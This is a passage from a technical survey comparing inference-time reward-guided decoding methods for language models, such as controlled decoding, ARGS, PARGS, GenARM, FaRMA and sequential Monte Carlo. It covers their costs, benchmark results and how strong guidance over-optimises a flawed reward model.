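| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯'s accuracy gains over controlled decoding are small, 0.6 to 2.2 points, and may not come from the formula. Q♯ also trains on text generated with its own guidance and replaces the squared error with a loss suited to yes-or-no outcomes. When Zhou and colleagues tested these two features, each added about one to two points.

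The difference in KL is much larger, and the formulas help to explain it. With rewards of 0 and 1, the exact factor is $1 + v(e^w - 1)$, where $v$ is the chance of a correct answer. If $w = 10$, the strength Zhou and colleagues used for Q♯, and two tokens lead to a correct answer 50% and 60% of the time, the exact rule favours the better token by a factor of 1.2, while controlled decoding favours it by $e^{1}$, or about 2.7. Controlled decoding exaggerates differences between tokens that both have a good chance of leading to a correct answer.

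Controlled decoding favours better tokens too weakly when success is rare. If one token never leads to a correct answer and the other does 5% of the time, the exact rule favours the second by a factor of about 1,100 and controlled decoding by 1.6. This is easy to fix for this kind of reward because the exact factor depends only on $v$, which an ordinary prefix scorer already estimates. With strong guidance, the exact rule is close to multiplying each token's probability by its chance of success, which is the rule Yang and Klein used in 2021.

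The two rules agree when the prefix already determines the reward. Zhou and colleagues tested a path-finding puzzle in which the unguided model guesses the first step at random and then follows that path to its end. The first step therefore determines the reward, and both decoders solved the puzzle almost perfectly.

### Small errors add up over a long text

Even the exact rule needs accurate estimates. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) analyse the effect of small errors in those estimates. In their example, the base model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random, and the target is text without any *c*. With a correct scorer, decoding would produce *a* and *b* equally often. Suppose instead that the scorer's estimate is 10% too high for every prefix that ends in *a*.

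At a single step this hardly matters, since a gets 52.4% instead of 50%. But over 400 letters, the decoder writes an average of 209.5 a's instead of 200, and chance alone would typically move the count by only about 10. The output becomes easier to tell from the target as the text gets longer, because the distance between the two distributions grows at least as fast as the error times the square root of the length, until it reaches a constant level.

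In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the scorer's estimates are correct but come one token late. The scorer then gives every candidate for the next token the same value, so the guidance has no effect. The late estimates could still show that the previous token was a mistake, so the researchers propose a decoder that sometimes deletes tokens and tries again. On a task of generating balanced brackets, this decoder achieved a better combination of accuracy and diversity than blockwise best-of-K with blocks of 1 to 16 tokens.

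A blockwise decoder can't revise earlier choices either, but it relies on the scorer far less often. For a 128-token response, the token-level decoder makes 128 guided choices, while a blockwise decoder with 32-token blocks makes four.

### How well it worked

Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, both as the base model and as the starting point for the prefix scorer. Their first reward was response length, measured as the logarithm of the number of tokens divided by 1,024. Longer responses aren't useful in themselves, but length is easy to measure exactly, so the result doesn't depend on a flawed reward model or judge.

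Blockwise CD-Q with K = 6 produced responses of about the same average length as best-of-K with K = 50, at about the same KL divergence. Both KL figures are upper bounds, which work out to 2.93 for best-of-50 and 2.88 for three blocks with K = 6. Token-level control also did better than DPO and a related training method, IPO, at a given KL.

Blockwise CD-FUDGE did much worse than blockwise CD-Q. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that noise is the reason, because CD-FUDGE's predictions were far noisier when they had both scorers predict the lengths of finished responses. This makes sense, since the highest of several noisy scores is often the one with the largest upward error.

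The results were weaker on helpfulness and harmlessness. There, the reward came from a model trained on human preferences, and PaLM 2-L, a larger model, judged the outputs against the base model's. Token-level control brought little improvement. Blockwise control helped substantially with either scorer but did not match best-of-K. On summaries of Reddit posts, blockwise CD-Q beat IPO but again fell short of best-of-K.

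The scorers' accuracy suggests why. Mudgal and colleagues took 1,500 pairs of complete responses with known human preferences and counted how often each scorer gave the preferred response the higher score. On test data, the reward model was right 70.9% of the time, CD-Q 63.1% and CD-FUDGE 62.9%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

These responses were complete, so the scorers only had to reproduce the reward model's judgement, not predict it. Even so, their advantage over guessing was more than a third smaller than the reward model's. Their scores for half-written responses are probably worse. Best-of-K used the reward model itself, so it had more accurate scores as well as complete responses to compare. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the scorers' lower accuracy to noisy training data. Another possible cause is that they trained the scorers on Reddit conversations but tested them here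 on a different dataset.

Controlled decoding can also be added to a model that has already had preference training. On a DPO model, blockwise CD-Q needed K = 8 to roughly match the result that took K = 32 on the original model. But at K = 4, plain best-of-K on the same DPO model did as well as blockwise CD-Q on helpfulness and harmlessness, so the prefix scorer's advantage in that setting is that it allows text to be shown sooner.

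Controlled decoding did less well when Wang, Lin and colleagues reran it in 2026 with two newer reward models. With Skywork, results got worse as the guidance became stronger, and with UltraRM, the improvement was negligible. The researchers concluded that the learned value function did not meaningfully estimate the final reward, though they had tried several learning rates and network designs, and training sets of 10,000 and 20,000 examples. One of those designs had worked in their other evaluations, where Qwen3-8B wrote the training responses, so a good value function is possible but apparently not easy to train.

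### Using the scorer with another base model

A value function is specific to one base model because it predicts the reward of a response as that model would finish it. A scorer trained for one model could therefore be inaccurate for another. Mudgal and colleagues tested this by using scorers they had trained on PaLM 2-XXS, without retraining, to guide PaLM 2-S for length and PaLM 2-XS for helpfulness and harmlessness. In both cases, CD-Q did about as well as best-of-K.

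This is encouraging for anyone who has trained a scorer and wants to upgrade the base model. With PPO or DPO, they would have to repeat the training. CD-Q matched best-of-K on helpfulness and harmlessness with a new model but fell short with the model used in its training. That is a little odd, so small differences between these curves probably don't mean much. The test also covered only one family of models. Yang and Klein's method, like the ARGS code, needs the scorer and base model to share a tokenizer.

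Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on 2.5 million partial solutions to mathematics problems. A DeepSeek model of the same size finished each solution, and the value model learned to predict from every prefix whether the final answer would be correct. They then used the value model to guide blockwise search with the DeepSeek model and with larger models, and compared the results with majority voting, which takes the most common answer from the same number of sampled solutions.

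| Model guided | Solutions per problem | Majority voting | Value-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 256 | 39.7 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 128 | 50.5 | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 64 | 59.6 | 61.0 |

The figures are average accuracies on four sets of competition problems. The value model transferred well to the 7B model. The gain on the 14B model is only slightly larger than the statistical error, and on one of the four competitions search scored 59.6 against 67.0 for voting. The smaller sampling budget may partly explain this, but a value model that has learned which solutions a small model can finish will also reject some that a stronger model could have completed correctly.

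### Block length and the division of samples

Mudgal and colleagues found that shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between quality and KL divergence. They tried nothing above 32 tokens because longer blocks would lose the efficiency advantage over best-of-K. The best block length Wang, Zhou and colleagues found for long mathematical solutions was 4,096 tokens. No single length is always best, and the right one seems to depend on how much text a scorer needs to tell a good start from a bad one.

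Fixed blocks can also end in the middle of a thought. CARDS, a baseline in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, instead divides the text based on the model's uncertainty about the next token. It resamples each segment until it accepts one, using a reward threshold that changes as the response gets longer. Another baseline keeps six partial responses at a time and extends each with six candidate chunks of up to 30 tokens, so the result depends less on any one early choice.

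Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, kept the blocks fixed and changed how many candidates each one gets. For most tasks they wrote 128 tokens in four blocks of 32, with 120 candidate blocks in total, the same amount of text as best-of-30. A uniform schedule gives every block 30 candidates. Their decay schedule gives the four blocks 64, 32, 16 and 8, and the growth schedule reverses that order. Averaged over their eight models, GPT-4.1 preferred the guided response to the unguided one in the following percentages of comparisons:

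| Task | Best-of-30 | Growth | Uniform | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | 70.5 | 72.0 | 75.4 | 77.9 |
| Harmlessness (HarmfulQA) | 79.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 | 88.1 |
| Positive film reviews (IMDb) | 80.8 | 79.5 | 84.7 | 87.2 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 55.1 | 56.6 | 62.8 | 67.9 |

The growth and decay schedules use the same four numbers in opposite order, so they have the same KL bound, 8.7. Decay, which puts the larger numbers first, does better by five to eleven points. It also does better than the uniform schedule, even though the uniform schedule has a higher bound, 9.7.

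With 300 prompts per model, the sampling error for a single result is about five points, so many of the individual comparisons are inconclusive. The growth schedule even came out ahead for DeepSeek-7B on mathematics, as did the uniform schedule for Qwen-2.5-7B on film reviews. The averages are more convincing because they show the same pattern on all four tasks. The mathematics scores are hard to interpret, however, because Pythia-6.9B won only 20% of its comparisons under the decay schedule, which would mean that guidance usually made its answers worse.

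Blockwise search beats best-of-K here, but it lost in Mudgal and colleagues' harmlessness test. Quamar and colleagues compare the methods at equal computation, whereas Mudgal and colleagues compare them at equal KL divergence. Best-of-30 has a KL bound of only 2.4, so with the same computation the blockwise decoders can move much further from the base model. The judge in the two harmlessness tests was also instructed to consider only harmlessness, so the results would not show any loss of helpfulness.

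Quamar and colleagues attribute the benefit of starting early to the greater variation in reward between candidates at that stage. On 50 prompts, the variance fell by 46% from the first block to the second and by more than 75% by the fourth. Later candidates differ less in reward because the text already written largely determines the response.

But early scores are also the least reliable. Quamar and colleagues applied ready-made reward models to the partial text instead of training a value function. On the harmlessness prompts, the correlation between the partial score and the final one was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Under the decay schedule, the most important choice therefore depends on the least reliable score, so an accurate value function would help most there.

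In all these blockwise searches, changing the block length or the number of candidates changes the distribution that the decoder samples from. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) avoids this with sequential Monte Carlo, a technique that keeps a set of partial responses, weights them by reward and copies the better ones more often. The method's target distribution over complete responses stays the same whether the blocks contain one token or many.

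## How should unfinished text be scored, and what does each way cost?

A decoder that uses rewards to guide text during generation must score unfinished text. ARGS does this with a reward model trained only on complete responses. In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that such a model's scores for fragments can be meaningless. Several methods try to produce better scores, and they require very different amounts of computation.

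### What the loss leaves open

The Bradley-Terry loss compares the rewards of two complete responses. It does not include rewards for unfinished text, so a reward model can minimise the loss while assigning arbitrary values to partial responses. Rashid and colleagues prove this in their first theorem.

In their example, the reward model gives no reward until the response ends, then gives the correct one. It predicts human choices as well as any other model with the same final rewards. But it would give a decoder no guidance until the last token, because all candidates would receive the same reward before then.

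The theorem concerns what the loss permits, but real networks are more constrained. They use the same weights for fragments and complete responses, and the start of a good answer often looks like a short good answer. In Quamar and colleagues' harmlessness test, for example, the early scores were unreliable but far from arbitrary.

### Training on prefixes

Rashid and colleagues' remedy, PARGS (Partial Alignment as Reward-Guided Sampling), trains the reward model on fragments too. It cuts both responses of a preference pair to their first $t$ tokens, assumes that the start of the preferred response is also the preferred start, and minimises

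$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^t_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y^t_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

for many values of $t$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the gap between two prefixes' scores then reflects how often, in the data, a response with the first prefix beats a response with the second.

In the introduction's example, response A begins with "Yes" and has a reward of 0, while B and C begin with "Perhaps" and have rewards of 1 and 2. If the base model wrote the training pairs, a "Perhaps" response would beat the "Yes" response in 77% of comparisons, which gives a score gap of 1.20. At $w = 1$, the decoder would open with "Perhaps" 69% of the time, compared with 70% under controlled decoding and 72% under the tilted distribution.

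So PARGS has meaningful scores but still misses the exact target. To see what it samples from instead, let $\pi_t$ be the tilted distribution over texts of exactly $t$ tokens, with probabilities proportional to $p\,e^{wr}$. For a candidate token $z$,

$$\frac{\pi_t(y^{t-1}, z)}{\pi_{t-1}(y^{t-1})} \propto p(z \mid x, y^{t-1})\; e^{\,w\,r(x, y^{t-1}, z)}$$

because everything that depends only on the existing text is the same for all candidates. The right side is the PARGS sampling rule. An ordinary next-token probability is also a ratio like the one on the left, but both of its parts come from a single distribution over complete responses. Here each length has its own distribution, and these generally don't fit together. Rashid and colleagues accept this as a necessary trade-off, since the exact rule requires a sum over all possible continuations.

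The inherited labels are a more practical worry. A response may lose only because of its last sentence, yet PARGS also learns to score its opening lower. This averages out with enough data, but Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), who also developed PARGS, point out in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* that a typical dataset contains only one or a few continuations of any given prefix.

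*From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) tries to clean up such labels by checking them against a larger reward model and dropping the pairs that fail. The larger model was also trained on complete responses, so the first theorem applies to it too. The paper justifies using it on empirical grounds, since large reward models agree with human preferences more often.

Rashid and colleagues tested PARGS on summaries of Reddit posts, on HH-RLHF dialogue and on UltraFeedback, a collection of varied instructions. The base models were GPT2-large, Llama-2-7b and Zephyr-7B. A separate reward model, trained on complete responses, scored 100 outputs per method:

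| Method | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |

The standard errors are mostly 0.2 to 0.3 in the first two columns and around 0.1 in the third. On summaries, training on prefixes clearly helped, and GPT-4 preferred PARGS to ARGS 73% of the time. On dialogue, the difference of 0.09 could easily be noise, and PARGS had the same average reward as ARGS when both decoded greedily. GPT-4 preferred PARGS in 49% of dialogue comparisons and called 11% ties.

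Best-of-10 was much better than PARGS on the two harder datasets, and GPT-4 also rated it higher, but it required far more computation. For dialogue, the reward model was about twenty times smaller than the base model, so scoring ten candidates per token with PARGS added only 47% to the computation, compared with 900% for best-of-10. With GPT2-large, whose reward model was relatively bigger, PARGS added 430%.

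### Finishing the text before scoring it

A decoder can also use an ordinary reward model by giving it complete responses, which it was trained to score. For each candidate token, the base model writes the rest of the response, called a rollout, and the reward model scores the result. Neither model needs new training. According to *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024), DeAL (Huang and colleagues, 2024) and Transfer Q\* (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) work this way.

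One rollout gives a noisy estimate of the value function. Averaging $r$ over many rollouts would give the value, and averaging $e^{wr}$ would give the factor in the exact token rule. With enough rollouts, decoding can therefore come as close to the tilted distribution as one likes, but few would accept the computation required.

For a 128-token response with k = 10 and one rollout per candidate, the decoder completes ten texts at every position. The first ten need 127 more tokens each, the next ten 126, and so on, for a total of 10 × 8,128 = 81,280 tokens. Adding the 128 ordinary steps gives 81,408 calls to the base model. The decoder calls the reward model only 1,280 times, the same number as in ARGS.

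To save time, the Transfer Q\* baseline in Xu and colleagues' experiments stops each rollout after 20 tokens. This reduces the base model's calls to about 23,600 if no rollout runs past token 128, but it also brings back the original problem of scoring partial text until near the end. The shortened version took 130.5 seconds per response, compared with 7.7 for ARGS. In separate comparisons with DPO, GPT-4 preferred Transfer Q\* 31% of the time and ARGS 24%. That is a small improvement for about seventeen times the waiting time, but these results are little evidence of how full rollouts would perform.

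### GenARM makes the reward a sum over tokens

Xu and colleagues' own method changes the form of the reward. GenARM's reward model is itself a small language model, $\pi_r$, and the reward of a response is the log-probability that this model gives it:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y^{t-1})$$

Training uses ordinary preference pairs of complete responses and the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with the sum multiplied by a constant. Each token then has a reward of its own, which the decoder adds to the base model's log-probability:

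$$\pi(z) \propto p(z \mid x, y^{t-1})\;\pi_r(z \mid x, y^{t-1})^{w}$$

A language model outputs probabilities for its entire vocabulary at once, so each step needs one call to the base model and one to the reward model. A 128-token response takes 128 calls to each, and decoding needs no shortlist of k candidates.

GenARM also trains only on complete responses, but the objection to ARGS applies less to it because $\pi_r$ assigns probabilities, which must add up to one. Once $\pi_r$ has the right probability for every complete response, the probability of any opening is the sum of the probabilities of the responses that begin with it. A conventional reward model's scores for complete responses don't determine its scores for partial ones in this way. With limited data, GenARM's link between the two is looser, because the training pairs cover only a tiny share of possible responses.

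Xu and colleagues prove that restricting rewards to this form does not rule out any tilted distribution. For any reward $r$, the function $\log\big(e^{r(x,y)} / \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}\big)$ is a log-probability and differs from $r$ only by a constant that depends on the prompt, so it gives the same tilted distribution. However, the theorem concerns only which rewards the model can represent, and sampling token by token does not reach that distribution.

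For the three responses A, B and C, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to $\pi_r$ probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so "Perhaps", which begins both B and C, gets 0.91. Multiplying by the base model's probabilities at $w = 1$ and rescaling gives "Perhaps" 87%, well above the correct 72%. The final shares of A, B and C are 13%, 46% and 41%, compared with 28%, 38% and 34% in the tilted distribution. This happens because $\pi_r$ adds up all the good continuations of "Perhaps" regardless of how likely the base model is to write them.

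The experimental results are nevertheless favourable. Xu and colleagues repeated the HH-RLHF test from the ARGS paper with the same fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and 300 prompts. GPT-4 preferred GenARM to ARGS 65% of the time and ARGS to GenARM 26%. Against DPO the split was 48% to 45%, a difference too small to separate the two methods with 300 prompts. GenARM makes a tenth as many reward calls as ARGS, but its 7.3 seconds per response was only slightly faster because ARGS can score its ten candidates in parallel. GenARM therefore reduces computation more than time.

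The reward model started as a copy of the base model. Before any training, multiplying the two models' token probabilities therefore squares each one, which is equivalent to sampling at half the temperature. Some of this effect probably survives training, so part of GenARM's advantage may come from less random sampling and not from learned preferences.

In a second test, a 7B reward model guided Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2, GenARM beat best-of-16 at every size. At 70B, it closed more than 70% of the gap between the base model and a version retrained with DPO, without training a 70B model. ARGS often produced gibberish as its responses grew longer. The gibberish fits the objection to scoring fragments with a full-response model, but too strong a guidance weight could also cause it.

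### One call for all candidates

FaRMA, the method from Rashid and colleagues' 2025 paper, also reduces the reward model's work to one call per token. Its network reads the text so far and returns a score for every possible next token. Controlled decoding's prefix scorer does this too, but the two learn different quantities. FaRMA learns from preference pairs, under the constraint that a prefix's score should equal the highest score among its one-token extensions:

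$$V(x, y^t) = \max_z V(x, y^t, z)$$

Applied repeatedly, this constraint gives each prefix the score of the best response that can follow it. "Perhaps" gets 2, the reward of C, whereas controlled decoding gives it the average, 1.25. If the constraint holds exactly, a decoder that always takes the highest-scoring token will reach the highest-scoring response. Rashid and colleagues construct cases in which PARGS and controlled decoding choose a worse response.

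This guarantee is about maximising reward, not sampling from the tilted distribution. At $w = 1$, a score of 2 would make "Perhaps" 83% likely, again well above 72%. The two aims converge only as $w$ grows. The maximum also does not depend on how improbable the best continuation is under the base model.

Rashid and colleagues ran FaRMA on the same three datasets as PARGS and found it faster than earlier reward-guided decoders, with competitive quality. FaRMA needs 128 reward calls for a 128-token response, while ARGS and PARGS each need 1,280 at k = 10.

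### Keeping several drafts

Sequential Monte Carlo reduces the damage that a bad partial score can do. The decoder writes several partial responses, usually called particles, in parallel. It extends each particle by a token or a block, multiplies its weight by a factor based on the reward, and occasionally resamples, copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low weights. Decoders commonly resample when the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i W_i^2$ for weights that sum to one, falls too low. Four particles with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have an effective sample size of about 3.3, while four with weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have one of about 1.06.

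He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling*, derive the factor for a tilted distribution. When the base model writes the extensions, it is

$$e^{\,w\,[\,r(x,\,y^t)\, -\, r(x,\,y^{t-1})\,]}$$

When the weight factors from every step of a response are multiplied together, the intermediate rewards cancel and only the final one remains. For example, if the reward model scores a draft one point too high halfway through and scores it correctly at the next step, then at $w = 1$ the draft's weight is 2.7 times too high until the next factor removes the excess. The result therefore approaches the tilted distribution with enough drafts, even if the partial scores are poor, but with only ten, a good draft may be lost before the correction.

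Scoring unfinished drafts with the existing reward model requires no extra training. Generating ten drafts of 128 tokens takes 1,280 base-model calls, and scoring them every 32 tokens takes 40 reward-model calls. Predicting more accurately how each draft will score once finished would reduce the number of wasted drafts, and twisted sequential Monte Carlo (Zhao et al., 2024) trains networks to make those predictions.

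*Sampling for Quality* instead uses short rollouts to estimate how unfinished drafts will turn out. After resampling, its decoder selects copied drafts with low rewards, proposes a new last block for each, and compares the old and new versions by how two continuations of each turn out. With 16 drafts, Qwen2.5-7B solved 87.8% of the programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 78.7% for the same sampler without the rollouts and 32.9% for ordinary sampling.

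These numbers don't carry over to human preferences. The reward came mainly from running unit tests, and HumanEval also measures whether code passes unit tests. If the tests were the same, the decoder was guided by the tests used to score its output. In a separate comparison at equal token budgets, best-of-K ranked its samples by the base model's own probabilities, so it had no access to the tests. The gain from rollouts is more convincing because both versions of the sampler used the same reward. He and colleagues used no reward model in their experiments.

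### The methods side by side

In the counts below, each text is a separate call, even where several would run in one batch. The counts use k = 10 for ARGS, PARGS and rollouts, and ten drafts with blocks of 32 tokens for sequential Monte Carlo.

| Method | Training data for the reward | Calls per token (base + reward) | Calls for 128 tokens | Exactness | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | Pairs of complete responses | 1 + 10 | 128 + 1,280 | No guarantee for partial text | LLaMA-7B, HH-RLHF: 64% wins or ties against greedy decoding |
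| PARGS | The same pairs, cut to prefixes | 1 + 10 | 128 + 1,280 | Ratio of two tilted distributions | GPT2-large, Reddit summaries: 73% wins against ARGS |
| Full rollouts | Pairs of complete responses | 636 + 10 on average | 81,408 + 1,280 | Approaches the exact rule with many rollouts | 20-token version, LLaMA-7B, HH-RLHF: 31% wins against DPO |
| GenARM | Pairs of complete responses | 1 + 1 | 128 + 128 | Can represent any reward, but samples inexactly | LLaMA-7B, HH-RLHF: 65% wins against ARGS |
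| FaRMA | Preference pairs, with the maximum constraint | 1 + 1 | 128 + 128 | Finds the highest-scoring response if the constraint holds | Reddit summaries, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback: faster, with competitive quality |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Any existing reward | 10 + 0.3 | 1,280 + 40 | Exact in the limit of many drafts | Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval: 87.8% with rollouts and unit tests |

Best-of-10 would need 1,280 base calls and ten reward calls, with each reward call scoring a complete response. Wang and colleagues' Metropolis-Hastings decoder also avoids scoring partial text, because it rewrites the end of a finished response and scores the new version. Both methods work with any reward model a developer already has, whereas PARGS, GenARM and FaRMA require a special one.

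Methods that score complete responses also do well on newer models. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a strong reward model of the same size and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate its responses to HH-RLHF prompts. The times are for 100 responses of up to 150 tokens.

| Method | What the reward model scores | Rating | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
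| No steering | – | 8.03 | – |
| ARGS | Every candidate token | 8.12 | 212 |
| CARDS | Segments | 8.41 | 92 |
| Rejection sampling | Complete responses | 8.57 | 100 |
| Best-of-64 | Complete responses | 8.67 | 201 |
| GGRO | Segments, at uncertain points | 8.75 | 252 |

ARGS took slightly longer than writing 64 complete responses and barely improved on the unsteered model. GGRO, the paper's own method, intervenes only where the base model's prediction of the next token is uncertain. It picks a token to insert using the reward model's gradient, which indicates how changing a token would affect the reward. It then lets the base model continue, repeats this a few times and keeps the segment with the highest reward. GGRO did slightly better than best-of-64.

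With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a weaker reward model, by contrast, ARGS raised the rating from 7.66 to 8.09, close to the 8.11 that best-of-64 and GGRO both reached. Scoring fragments with a full-response reward model can evidently work, but the result depends on the pairing of language model and reward model. The comparison does not include PARGS, GenARM, FaRMA or sequential Monte Carlo, so it does not show whether specially trained token rewards would beat best-of-64 on these models.

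## What happens when the reward is wrong or the guidance too strong?

Better scoring of unfinished text helps a decoder find responses that the reward model rates highly, but it does not correct the reward model's mistakes. Over-optimisation occurs when the measured reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

### One rare response with the wrong score

Suppose a model can give three responses to a prompt, A, B and C. The reward model scores A and B correctly. C is a bad response that the base model almost never writes, so the reward model probably wasn't trained on anything like it. The reward model wrongly gives C a reward of 8.

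| Response | Base probability | Measured reward | True value | Probability at w = 0.5 | Probability at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 1 | 60% | 28% |
| B | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | 36% | 10% |
| C | 0.1% | 8 | −1 | 4% | 62% |

The expected true value is 0.499 without steering, 0.56 at $w = 0.5$ and −0.34 at $w = 1$. The best setting is about $w = 0.4$, and anything above about 0.62 is worse than not steering. But the expected measured reward rises from 0.51 to 0.92 to 5.21, so a developer who looked only at that number would choose $w = 1$, the worst of the three settings.

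The exponential causes the damage. At $w = 1$, tilting multiplies C's weight by $e^8$, or about 2,981, and A's by 2.72, so C's base probability of one in a thousand does little to keep it from being chosen.

Best-of-K is less vulnerable to reward errors because it uses only the order of the rewards, so a score of 8 does no more harm than a score of 1.1. It also can't return any response more than K times as often as the base model writes it. Best-of-16 returns C 1.6% of the time and A almost all the rest, which gives a true value of 0.97. That limit loosens as K grows, and best-of-1,000 returns C 63% of the time.

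### Over-optimisation in ARGS

The fall in ARGS's reward at high $w$ is a different failure from over-optimisation. Wang, Lin and colleagues looked for over-optimisation by running ARGS on Qwen3-8B with HH-RLHF prompts at four guidance strengths, from $w = 0.5$ to $w = 2$. They then used GPT-4 to compare 300 of the responses at each strength with unsteered ones.

ARGS showed no sign of trouble at $w = 0.5$. As $w$ increased, the average reward kept rising, but GPT-4 eventually rated the unsteered model's response better than ARGS's in more than 60% of comparisons.

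They then capped the reward of each candidate token at 5 or at 2. Both caps lowered the measured reward and improved GPT-4's verdicts at the higher strengths, and the cap of 2 eliminated the over-optimisation. In the worked case, a cap of 2 likewise helps: it lowers C's score from 8 to 2 and raises the true value at $w = 1$ from −0.34 to 0.72.

### Reshaping the reward

The drawback of a cap is that every response above it gets the same reward. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore ask which reward between 0 and a bound $B$ a developer should give the decoder. They treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower then chooses its best response. The developer leads by picking a reward, and the steered model follows by producing the tilted distribution for that reward. The developer wants that distribution to score well on the original reward, and can give the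 decoder a different reward to achieve this.

Their motivating example is a model that gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%. The user values these at 1 and 2. Tilting by those values at $w = 1$ raises the neutral answer to only 23%, while rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%. (With two responses, this is the same as tripling $w$. The benefit of shaping has to come from adjusting the strength separately for each prompt.)

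The best bounded reward turns out to be a threshold. Every response whose original reward is above $m$ gets $B$, and every response below it gets 0. The right $m$ equals the average original reward that the steered model then achieves, and a simple search finds it from about ten sampled responses. In practice a hard threshold is too sensitive to small differences, so the method uses a smooth version:

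$$r_{\text{shaped}} = B \cdot \sigma\big(\alpha\,(r - m)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how sharp the step is.

In the worked case with $B = 2$ and $w = 1$, the hard threshold is 0.89. A and C both get a reward of 2, and the true value rises to 0.88. But with $B = 10$, the threshold rises to 7.7, only C clears it, and C gets 96% of the probability. Shaping maximises the measured reward more effectively, so only a small $B$ protects against a misjudged response.

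Wang, Lin and colleagues tested shaping with ARGS and controlled decoding. The rewards below come from the same model that guided the decoder, and the last column compares shaped guidance with ordinary guidance.

| Decoder, model and data | Unsteered | Ordinary reward | Shaped reward | Shaped wins or ties (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS, Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 | 66.7% |
| ARGS, Qwen3-8B, SHP | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 | 75.3% |
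| ARGS, Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 | 59.3% |
| ARGS, Llama-3-8B, SHP | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 | 66.7% |
| Controlled decoding, Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 | 69.0% |
| Controlled decoding, Qwen3-8B, SHP | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.37 | 64.0% |

The table has no Llama rows for controlled decoding because the method failed to improve Llama even with the ordinary reward. ARGS raised Llama's reward by 2.11 points on HH-RLHF, so the reward model was usable there.

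The gains from shaping are consistent but modest, and the GPT-4 column again counts ties as successes.

A check with a second reward model is more informative. When Skywork-Llama guided ARGS and Skywork-Qwen scored the results, shaping raised the score from 3.20 to 3.40. When Skywork-Qwen guided ARGS and a third model, UltraRM, scored the results, the score barely changed, from −4.58 to −4.52. Skywork-Qwen and UltraRM ranked 40% of response pairs in opposite orders and agreed on the best of ten responses for only 20% of prompts. All three are public reward models trained on general human preferences. If they disagree this much, a gain under one of them is weak evidence of a gain for any particular group.

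Shaping needs no extra labels to find its threshold, which helps when a population is small, but someone still has to notice when guidance has become too strong. Wang, Lin and colleagues chose the best-performing $w$ before over-optimisation or oversteering set in, and they used GPT-4's verdicts to define over-optimisation. For a particular community, its own members would have to make those judgements.

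### Calibrating a pool of models

The decoder can also learn how far to trust each of its models. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, start by adding an exponent to the tilted distribution:

$$q(y) \propto p(y)^{a}\, e^{w r(y)}$$

An exponent $a$ above 1 sharpens the base model, which makes its rare responses rarer. In the worked case, setting $a = 2$ at $w = 1$ gives more weight to the base model's low probability for C, which cuts C from 62% to 0.3% and brings the true value to 0.73.

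The same form extends to any number of models. Each model scores a response with a log-probability or a reward, and each score has a weight. The decoder samples several responses from one model and uses the weighted sum of the scores to choose among them. The method sets the weights, which can be negative, to maximise the share of right answers on a small set of prompts with known answers.

To test this, they paired LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images as input, with an artificial reward that favoured the wrong answer at a chosen rate. The task was ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. LLaVA alone scored 63.4% when sampling and 66.1% when it always took its most probable answer. Combining the model and the reward, with weights calibrated on 200 questions, was generally more accurate than using either alone. When the reward was right less than 40% of the time, its weight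 became negative, because an answer favoured by such a reward is probably wrong.

The demonstration is clean, but it tested the kind of errors that calibration handles best. The error rate was fixed across the dataset, so 200 examples were enough to measure it. In the worked case, C would probably never appear among 200 examples, and calibration would then treat the reward as reliable.

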